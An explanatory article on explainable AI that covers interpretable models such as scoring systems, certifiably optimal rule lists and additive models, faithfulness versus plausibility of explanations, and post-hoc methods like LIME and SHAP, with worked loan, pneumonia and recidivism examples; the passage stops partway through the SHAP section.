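# Explainable AI: interpretable models, after-the-fact explanations and language models as explainers

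## What counts as an explanation of a model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to help people understand why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. This matters most where models influence decisions about people, such as in medicine, lending and criminal justice, and where the models are too complex for even their builders to follow. Some researchers reserve "interpretability" for models that a person can understand directly and "explainability" for methods that account for the outputs of more complex models. Others use the two words interchangeably, as Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Explainability of Large Language Models*. Both concepts are easier to see in a model small enough to write out.

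### A model that fits on one line

Suppose a lender wants software to decide on small loans. The lender has records of past borrowers: income, debts, years in the current job, and whether the person repaid. Income, debts and years in the job are the features, the input quantities from which the software must work. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in a formula until its output matches the repayment records as closely as possible, and the formula with its numbers settled is a trained model. Say that training ends here, with money in thousands:

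score = −2 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debts + 0.20 × years in job

The model's prediction is its output for a new applicant. The lender approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of 40, debts of 15 and two years in her job scores −2 + 2.0 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −1.1, so the lender refuses her.

An interpretable model is one whose rules or terms a person can read and follow, so it needs no separate explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) places linear models among the most interpretable, because the sign and size of each weight give the direction and strength of a feature's influence.

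Even here, "why was she refused?" has several correct answers. One is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to this one output. The contribution is measured against a baseline, which is a reference input or average, and the choice of baseline can change the answer considerably.

| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution measured from zero | Contribution measured from the average applicant |
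|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Debts | 15 | 10 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

Measured from zero, her income counts in her favour. Measured from the average applicant, it counts against her. Neither column contains a mistake.

A counterfactual explanation instead states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. With an income of 62, she would have scored exactly zero and the lender would have approved the loan. The lender would also have approved it if her debts had been 4.

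Readable weights can also be misleading. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that when features are correlated, their weights don't adequately show what each feature contributes. For example, if people who stay longer in a job also earn more, training can shift weight between job tenure and income with little effect on the predictions.

### From four numbers to billions

A neural network can take the same three features but passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The list of numbers a layer computes for a given input is called its activation, and it becomes the next layer's input. A loan network with one layer of 100 units and a single output has 501 adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with four in the formula. No single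 parameter is "the weight of income", because income enters all 100 units and is combined there with debts and years in the job. Because the units apply nonlinear functions, an extra thousand in income may raise one applicant's score and lower another's.

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. Such models typically have billions of parameters. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe them as still being black boxes. Reading a billion parameters at one per second would take about 32 years, and it would explain little because the parameters have no labels and what each one does depends on the rest.

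A model is called a "black box" if its workings are hidden from the user or if they are too complex for a person to follow. The lender's one-line formula is a black box to the applicant only while the lender keeps it secret. Publishing a large language model's parameters lets people study the model, but its workings are still too complex to follow.

If nobody can read a model, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training rather than read from the model's own structure. The model being explained is the target model, and the method or model that produces the explanation is the explainer. An explainer might compute feature attributions, fit a short formula that imitates the target model, or, if it is a language model, write a paragraph. A language model's own account of why it gave an answer is a self-explanation.

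The line between interpretable models and other models is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. For example, many language-processing networks compute attention weights, which set how much each input word counts at a given step. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflected the networks' reasoning.

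Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the decision to refuse this applicant, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. According to Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019), local explanations suit a person who plans to review every decision, while a global explanation suits people who must validate a model before it runs without review. For the linear formula, one line explains both a single output and the whole model. For a black box, even many local explanations may not explain the model as a whole.

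### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that also receives each applicant's postcode and, after training, relies almost entirely on it. The lender then uses an explainer that fits a simple rule to the network's outputs, which is that people who earn more than 45 are approved. This rule is false as a description of how the network decides, but it reproduces 95 of every 100 decisions because better-paid people in this town tend to live in the favoured districts. Loan officers find the rule sensible because they would have looked at income themselves, and applicants find it disappointing but fair. The network still turns down well-paid people from the other districts, so an applicant from one of them who acts on the explanation by finding a better-paid job, without moving house, will be refused again.

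Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes how the target model reached its output, while plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. The income rule is very plausible but hardly faithful. An explanation that listed only postcode would be faithful, but a loan officer might well take it for a malfunction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong prediction as easily as a correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

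The 95-in-100 agreement, which researchers call fidelity, shows that the rule and the network mostly give the same outputs. It doesn't show that the rule is faithful, because the two may reach those outputs for different reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani give an extreme case in which two features always move together. An explanation can then match the model on every input while using only the feature that the model ignores.

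Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how such explanations affect people's trust in a model. Their model used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit a new crime. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations of it. Of those who saw the rules, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that replaced race and gender with earlier jail terms and missed court dates. That explanation agreed with the model on 98.2% of cases not used in training. Another explanation agreed on 98.9% but mentioned race and gender, and only 10% of the students who saw it said yes. The percentages are rough because the 41 students were split into four groups, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanation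 without race and gender to mislead, so the experiment shows that a high-fidelity explanation can lead people to trust a model they shouldn't. It doesn't estimate how often this happens unintentionally.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, these tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or range of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses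 information, so anyone who looks for an input where the two diverge will find one.

Language models make the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations more pressing because they are so good at producing plausible ones. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute the plausibility of self-explanations to training on vast amounts of human writing and further training on human feedback. This training teaches a model to produce text that resembles human reasoning, but it does not guarantee that the text describes how the model arrived at its answer.

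### Where the field came from and whom it serves

Early AI systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, applied if-then rules written by hand. Scott, Clancey and colleagues observe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that for such a system an explanation "can simply entail printing each rule", or its translation into English. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that made the question relevant, or HOW to see what had established an earlier conclusion. Learned models often contain no rules to print. The abbreviation XAI goes back to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but it became popular through a programme of DARPA, the research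 agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). An earlier account, Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), lists three strategies: neural networks that learn more explainable internal features, interpretable models, and "model induction", which infers an approximate readable model from a black box's inputs and outputs. Since 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models to explain both other models and the language models' own answers.

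MYCIN's history also shows that different people want different things from an explanation. Its builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that the first explanation command was a debugging aid that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. This helped the programmer who had added it, but the command became useful to physicians only after the team translated the rules into English.

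A developer looking for faults wants to know how the model behaves over many cases and can tolerate technical output. For the developer of the postcode network, an explanation that reveals an embarrassing fault is valuable, and giving a plausible explanation instead does harm.

Someone who supervises individual decisions, such as a loan officer or a physician, sees one prediction at a time and must accept or override it. This is roughly the user DARPA had in mind. Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a data-analysis system's recommendations to pursue. Participants in the programme stress in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that explanations had to reach users as well as developers. The danger for the supervisor is overreliance, or accepting the system's output when it is wrong. An explanation can reduce that danger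 without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, while learning nothing true about the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore need separate evidence to show that an explanation helps users and that it is faithful.

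The person affected by a decision usually has no access to the model and cares about only one case. She may want to know what to change before applying again, which a counterfactual explanation can show. She may also want to know whether she has grounds to contest the refusal, and the law in some places gives her rights on this. To contest it, she most needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, because if the model used her postcode and the explanation mentions only her income, she will not think to object to the use of postcodes.

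People who run a system also want explanations to help persuade others to accept it. MYCIN's builders list acceptance and persuasion among their reasons for wanting explanations, and in their survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. MYCIN persuaded people by showing them the rules it had applied, but a plausible explanation of a black box can persuade them whether or not it is faithful.

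Researchers disagree about whether and how to explain models, and most lean towards one of four positions. The first is to use interpretable models, at least where the stakes are high, so that no separate explanation is needed. The second is to choose the model that performs best and explain it after training with post-hoc methods. The third, which is more recent, is to use language models as explainers, since they can describe a model in ordinary words and answer questions about it. The fourth is to test systems thoroughly, before and during use, and rely less on explanations of any kind.

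## The case for models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If a readable explanation agreed with a black box on every possible input, it could make all the predictions itself, and nobody would need the black box. Unless the black box was needlessly complicated, a simpler explanation must therefore disagree with it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of inputs, the explanation is wrong on the other 10%, and a person who receives a single explanation can't tell whether her case is one of them.

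This holds for explanations that imitate the model, such as the income rule that reproduced 95 of every 100 loan decisions, but not for every kind. A counterfactual explanation such as "With an income of 62 you would have been approved" is a claim about one changed input, and the lender can check it by running the model. Rudin instead objects to counterfactual explanations because the smallest change may differ from person to person. Paying off $1,000 of debt is easy for one applicant and unaffordable for another.

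Rudin is more concerned that an explanation can use different features from the black box, as the income rule did. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores. The formula depended on race, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that contains race can track the scores even if COMPAS never uses race. Rudin would rather call such formulas "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

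Her other complaints are practical. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see inside it may not know to allow for that. It also needs more than 130 answers. If clerks mistype 1% of answers at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Any model that relies on a long questionnaire has this problem, whether or not it is a black box, but a short readable model avoids most of it. When a black box with a separate explainer goes wrong, its developers have to check both models for the fault.

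In *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025), Swamy, Frej and Käser restate the case with large neural networks in mind. They argue that people who act on a prediction need an explanation within seconds. It should be accurate about the model, suggest an action, make sense to non-specialists and stay consistent across similar cases. Post-hoc methods can take tens of minutes, and different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Unlike Rudin, Swamy and colleagues expect developers to keep preferring large networks to traditional readable models, so they want networks that are interpretable by design.

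One of their designs, InterpretCC, has a layer that selects a few groups of features for each input and passes only those on, each to its own smaller network. The explanation is the list of selected groups, and the smaller networks are certain to have used nothing else. But the list doesn't show how a smaller network combined its features, and the selecting layer presumably has to look at the other features to reject them. Swamy and colleagues also concede that such an explanation is only as useful as the features. In a breast-cancer dataset, for example, the groups describe cell nuclei, which a patient can't do anything about.

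### Scores that a person can add up

Rudin uses "interpretable" loosely, for a model whose form the designer has restricted so that people in a particular field can use it. For data tables with meaningful columns, such a model usually has few terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

Scoring systems, among the oldest readable models, are linear models with few features and whole-number weights, so a person can add up the points on paper. Physicians have developed hundreds of them. In criminal justice they go back at least to 1928, when Burgess's model for predicting parole violations gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A readable model can still be a bad one, but people can see what is wrong with Burgess's without a separate explanation.

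RiskSLIM, a program by Berk Ustun and Rudin, produces scoring systems from data. One of them predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release. It gives a point to people aged 18 to 24 at release, a point for earlier arrests under local ordinances, and further points according to the number of earlier arrests. It takes a point away from people aged 40 or over. The total converts to a risk:

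| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Among men with no earlier arrests, a 45-year-old scores −1, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, and a 20-year-old scores 1, which corresponds to a risk of 50%.

Finding good points is harder than the result suggests. The obvious way is to fit a logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, and round its weights, but Rudin reports that this tends to give inaccurate scores. RiskSLIM lets each feature have any whole number of points from −10 to 10 and looks for the combination that minimises

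average loss on the training data + λ × number of features with non-zero points

The loss is large when the score gave a low probability to what happened, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for each extra feature. With ten features there are 21¹⁰ combinations, or about 17 trillion. RiskSLIM replaces the curved loss with planes that lie beneath it, solves this easier problem, and adds planes where the approximation is too loose. According to Rudin, it finishes within minutes for a moderate number of features. One of her collaborators had spent months trying to build a screening scale for adult ADHD by hand before RiskSLIM helped him.

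A newer method avoids regression. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) argues that scores derived from a regression inherit its assumptions, which may not hold. It instead builds the score from simple decision rules by gradient boosting, a technique that adds many small models one after another, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. The result is still a table of points that a person can add up.

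### Rule lists with a certificate

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction. A rule list is a simpler version, in which the reader goes down the list and takes the prediction of the first rule that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, print the following list, which their program CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida:

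1. If the person is 18–20 years old and male, predict re-arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS chose it as the list with the smallest value of

share of training cases that the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

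In most of the Broward experiments λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least half a per cent of the training cases, or about 31 people in 6,200.

Older programs such as CART, from 1984, build a tree one question at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that moment without exploring alternatives. When the result is poor, nobody can tell whether the program searched badly or whether no short tree would have done better. CORELS removes this doubt for rule lists by accounting for every possible list. The Broward records yield about 122 candidate conditions, which can form some 25 billion lists of five rules, so CORELS has to eliminate most lists without trying them.

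CORELS does this by building lists from the top down. Once a rule applies to a person, no later rule can change that person's prediction, so the opening rules' mistakes remain in every longer list that starts with them. Those mistakes, plus λ for each rule so far, give a minimum total for all of those longer lists. Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and gets 33.5% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.335 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.350. CORELS then tries two opening rules that together misclassify 34.1% of all cases. Their minimum is 0.341 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.351, so CORELS drops them, along with the 1.7 million five-rule lists that begin with them.

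Other bounds shrink the search further. A rule that catches less than a share λ of the cases can't reduce the error by as much as its penalty adds, and when several openings contain the same conditions in different orders, CORELS keeps only the best order. By the end it has examined or ruled out every list, so its result comes with a certificate that no other list made from these conditions does better on the training data by this measure. On the Broward data the search took less than a minute. The same objective works for decision trees, with end points counted instead of rules, but there are far more trees than lists of the same depth.

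The certificate doesn't cover new cases, so Angelino and colleagues tested the lists against COMPAS on 6,907 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They trained CORELS on nine tenths of the records and tested it on the rest, doing this ten times with a different tenth held back each time. The resulting lists, whose age bands differ slightly from those above, were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting its medium and high scores as predictions of re-arrest. Each method's accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points from one round to the next, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either is more accurate.

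This is good evidence that a court in Broward County gains no accuracy from asking 130 questions, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. CORELS was trained on records from the same county it was tested on, which may have given it an advantage. Both methods were also wrong about a third of the time, and Angelino and colleagues accept that current justice data don't support highly accurate predictions. COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published it.

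The list's readability did help with the dispute over race. Both methods wrongly predicted re-arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones, although the CORELS lists contain no rule about race. Angelino and colleagues could point to a likely reason in the rules, which use age and past crimes. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes (4.4 on average, compared with 2.6). This doesn't make the list fair, and they don't claim that it does, but it gives people something definite to argue about. Transparency also doesn't prevent clerical errors. Courts have miscalculated even the Arnold Foundation's Public Safety Assessment, an open score with only nine factors, in serious criminal cases.

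### One curve for each feature

Rule lists and scoring systems are coarse. A person's predicted risk jumps on a birthday and then stays flat for years. A generalised additive model allows finer detail by replacing each weight in a linear formula with a curve:

score = intercept + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each curve takes one feature and returns a contribution, and the model adds the contributions up. To predict a yes-or-no outcome, it then turns the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−score). Here is the calculation for an invented pneumonia patient:

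| Term | Contribution | Score so far | Risk of death so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Age | +0.8 | −1.2 | 23% |
| Blood pressure | +0.5 | −0.7 | 33% |
| Asthma | −0.4 | −1.1 | 25% |

The table shows the model's entire calculation. Without the asthma term, the patient's risk would be about 33% instead of 25%. Because the contributions add up in the score rather than in the percentages, the same −0.4 makes less difference to a patient at low risk, lowering a 12% risk to about 8%.

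Statisticians have used additive models since the 1980s, usually with smooth curves. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released the explainable boosting machine as free software from Microsoft. This model learns the curves by gradient boosting. All the curves start flat. The program fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, using only age, and adds a small fraction of the result to the age curve. It then does the same for blood pressure and each of the other features before returning to age. Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 such rounds for the best results. Because the program takes small steps in turn, the order of the features hardly matters, even when they overlap. If it fitted age first and in large steps, the age curve would absorb whatever age and blood pressure have in common. Each finished curve is a lookup table, so a prediction takes a few lookups and one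 sum.

Some effects involve two features. After fitting the single curves, the program ranks all pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and adds the best few. A person can read each pair as a heat map with one feature along each side. A pneumonia model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One pair combined age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest.

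Such models are useful to lenders, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes two recent kinds, the explainable boosting machine and penalised logistic tree regression, as promising. Penalised logistic tree regression uses very shallow decision trees to find rules, then weighs those rules in a logistic regression.

### The asthma curve

In the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate program learned readable rules from the same data. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that, according to one of these rules, a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

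Doctors consider asthma a serious danger to such patients, but when the team asked them about the rule, they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

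The team chose logistic regression over the network for use on patients. They knew of ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. But they worried that it might contain similar patterns that nobody had found, for instance about pregnant women, who may also receive aggressive treatment.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairs on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The model was also slightly more accurate than a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and logistic regression. On 4,352 patients held back for testing, its AUC was 0.8576, compared with 0.8460 for the random forest and 0.8432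 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.

An expert can repair such a model by hand, either by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term's contributions average zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't push predictions up or down overall. In the worked example, removing the term raises the patient's predicted risk from 25% to 33%, and changing it from −0.4 to +0.4 raises the risk to 43%. The data can't show which figure is right, because they contain few asthmatic patients who went without prompt care, so the expert has to rely on her own judgement.

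Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column before training doesn't solve the problem. Other features, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, are likely to correlate with asthma, and a retrained model can shift part of the misleading effect onto them, where it is harder to see. He advises keeping the column so that the pattern shows up in its own term, and then editing that term.

Testing on held-back patients would not have exposed the fault either, because those patients had received the same care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) says the model is "rewarded with high accuracy" for such predictions. These predictions are correct for an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care, and become dangerous only when a hospital uses them to decide who gets that care.

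The pneumonia case is the best single argument for readable models, because reading the rules revealed a fault that an ordinary accuracy test would have counted as a success. But it is only one case, and it depended on someone looking at the rule and knowing enough medicine to doubt it. In at least one experiment, readable models did not help people spot errors. Caruana also infers that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern because the rule program had learned it. This inference is plausible, but it does not test the network.

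Caruana and colleagues also learned about their data by reading the curves. The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when they checked, they found no patients in that range. The dataset recorded a zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured.

### What the supporters concede

The curves describe correlations, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading them as causal. Adding or removing a feature and retraining the model changes the curves of correlated features. Their age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, but either jump could be an accident of the sample, and they could not tell whether it was. They drew error bars by training the model 100 times on resampled data, but noted that this method understates the uncertainty. *Statistical Inference for Explainable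 Boosting Machines* (2026) develops statistical theory for such models, and its computations ran on a single desktop computer.

The number of terms is a more serious difficulty. An expert can look through the 56 terms of the pneumonia model. But Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed only the six terms that contributed most for each of three patients, and estimated that fewer than 100 terms matter for a typical patient. The arithmetic behind any single prediction is exact, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls explainable boosting machines "completely interpretable". But a misleading term like the one for asthma could go unread among thousands, and even 100 terms is far more than the seven or so that Rudin thinks people can keep in mind.

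Interpretable models also take more work to build. Rudin grants that restricting a model's form makes it harder to train, that choosing the restrictions takes an analyst who knows the field well, and that many organisations have none. She thinks the extra work is worth it where a flawed model could do serious harm. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the models and correcting the data improved it significantly.

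Rudin sees no technical remedy for the financial obstacle to interpretable models. A company can charge for each COMPAS score, but hardly for a list of three rules. She therefore proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She expects one to exist often, because most datasets allow many different models of about the same accuracy. Her milder proposal would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

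All of these methods need inputs that are meaningful individually, such as age or prior arrests, and pixels are not. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that a single pixel gives no clue to why a model classified an image as it did, and that its value can change without any visible change in the picture. A scoring system based on the brightness of seven pixels would therefore be useless, even though it would be short. Rudin accepts that models with few terms make no sense for images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them. She instead proposes networks that compare parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. This approach gives up the short formula and keeps only the requirement that the explanation be part of the model's own calculation.

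## The case for explaining a black box after training

Post-hoc methods explain a model that already exists. A bank may have bought its fraud detector from a supplier, and a hospital may have spent years getting an image classifier approved. A post-hoc method runs such a model, or reads its internal numbers, without changing it, so its predictions stay just as accurate. Mumuni and Mumuni place most explanation methods in this group. They grant that such explanations may be unfaithful, but point out that building explanations into a model's design can constrain the model and make it less accurate.

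Redesigning an image classifier to make it interpretable can make it less accurate. Class activation mapping, an early way to show which part of a picture a network relied on, needed a particular kind of final layer, so most networks had to be rebuilt and retrained to use it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that this raised the share of wrong first guesses from 30.4% to 33.4% for VGG-16, a standard image network. The method introduced in that paper produces a similar map from the original network. A developer might therefore prefer to explain a good network without changing it, though this one result doesn't show that interpretable models are always less accurate.

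For some tasks, nobody knows how to build a readable model that works well. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give text as an example. A scoring system with five to ten features is unsuitable there because the evidence is spread over thousands of words. They also want an explainer that treats every model as a black box, so that a developer can compare two quite different models and use the same tool on future ones.

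Rudin's objection was that a simple imitation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Post-hoc methods have two ways round it. One is to imitate the model only in the neighbourhood of a single input. The other is to skip imitation and divide the model's actual output among its features by a fixed rule. LIME does the first, SHAP and integrated gradients do the second, and Grad-CAM reads a rougher answer off a network's internal layers. (Counterfactual explanations are post-hoc too, since anyone who can run a model can search for them.)

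### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Suppose a black box gives a 16-word email a spam probability of 0.9. LIME explains this in four steps:

1. It describes the email by parts that a person can recognise, here the 16 words, each of which can be present or absent. In a photograph the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The black box itself may use quite different inputs, such as a long list of numbers for each word.
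2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted (or patches greyed out), and runs the black box on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. It fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs, in which close copies count for more.

The weight in step 3 is exp(−distance² / σ²), where σ (sigma) sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance. If the 16 words are all different, a copy that keeps k of them is at a distance of 1 − √(k/16) from the original. With σ at 0.25, a copy that keeps nine words has a distance of 0.25 and a weight of 0.37, while one that keeps four has a distance of 0.5 and a weight of 0.02.

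Step 4 looks for the explanation g that minimises

sum over all copies of weight × (black box's output − g's output)² + Ω(g)

Ω (omega) penalizes complexity. For text and images it is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more, so K limits the length of the explanation. Finding the best K parts would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The user sees those weights, perhaps +0.3 for "winner" and −0.1 for "meeting".

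LIME took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME can't handle. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of patches will show why. If the model's output is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will fit it, although LIME can measure the misfit on its copies and report it.

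The most persuasive example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A second version, trained after many such words were removed, did worse on the held-back posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). A developer who compared only the test scores would have chosen the wrong version. Most crowd workers with no training in machine learning chose the right one after seeing explanations of how each version classified a few posts.

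Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether explanations would expose a fault they had planted in a classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

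| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group. But no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have spotted the snow on a second look, as 12 had on the first. The fault was also the easiest kind to show with highlighted patches, because the snow had a definite place in the picture and everyone knows it is not part of a wolf.

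### SHAP

A LIME explanation depends on settings such as σ, and Ribeiro and colleagues chose these by rule of thumb. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee wanted a rule for dividing credit that follows from stated principles. They took it from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally (1953). Their method is called SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

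Take a model with two features, A and B. Its output is 0.10 when neither is known, 0.20 when only A is known, 0.40 when only B is known, and 0.80 when both are. How much of the rise from 0.10 to 0.80 belongs to A? The answer depends on whether A arrives first or second, so the Shapley value averages the two orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |
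| B first, then A | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The two averages sum to 0.70, which is the whole difference. On their own, A adds 0.10 and B adds 0.30. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are known, and the Shapley value gives each of them half of it.

With more features the same averaging gives the general formula. If F is the set of all features and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known, feature i receives

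φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [ f(S with i added) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always one half, and with three it is one third or one sixth.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the formula needs a definition of f(S). SHAP defines it as the model's average output over cases that share the known values. In practice, the program usually keeps the known values and fills in the others at random from the data, as if the features were independent. This can create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old loan applicant who has spent 30 years in her job. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average. These are the contributions "measured from the average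 applicant" in the loan example.

The other obstacle is the number of sets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and 30 have over a billion. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the values from a sample of subsets. It works like LIME, with a weighted linear regression on altered copies, but it drops the complexity penalty and replaces the distance-based weight with

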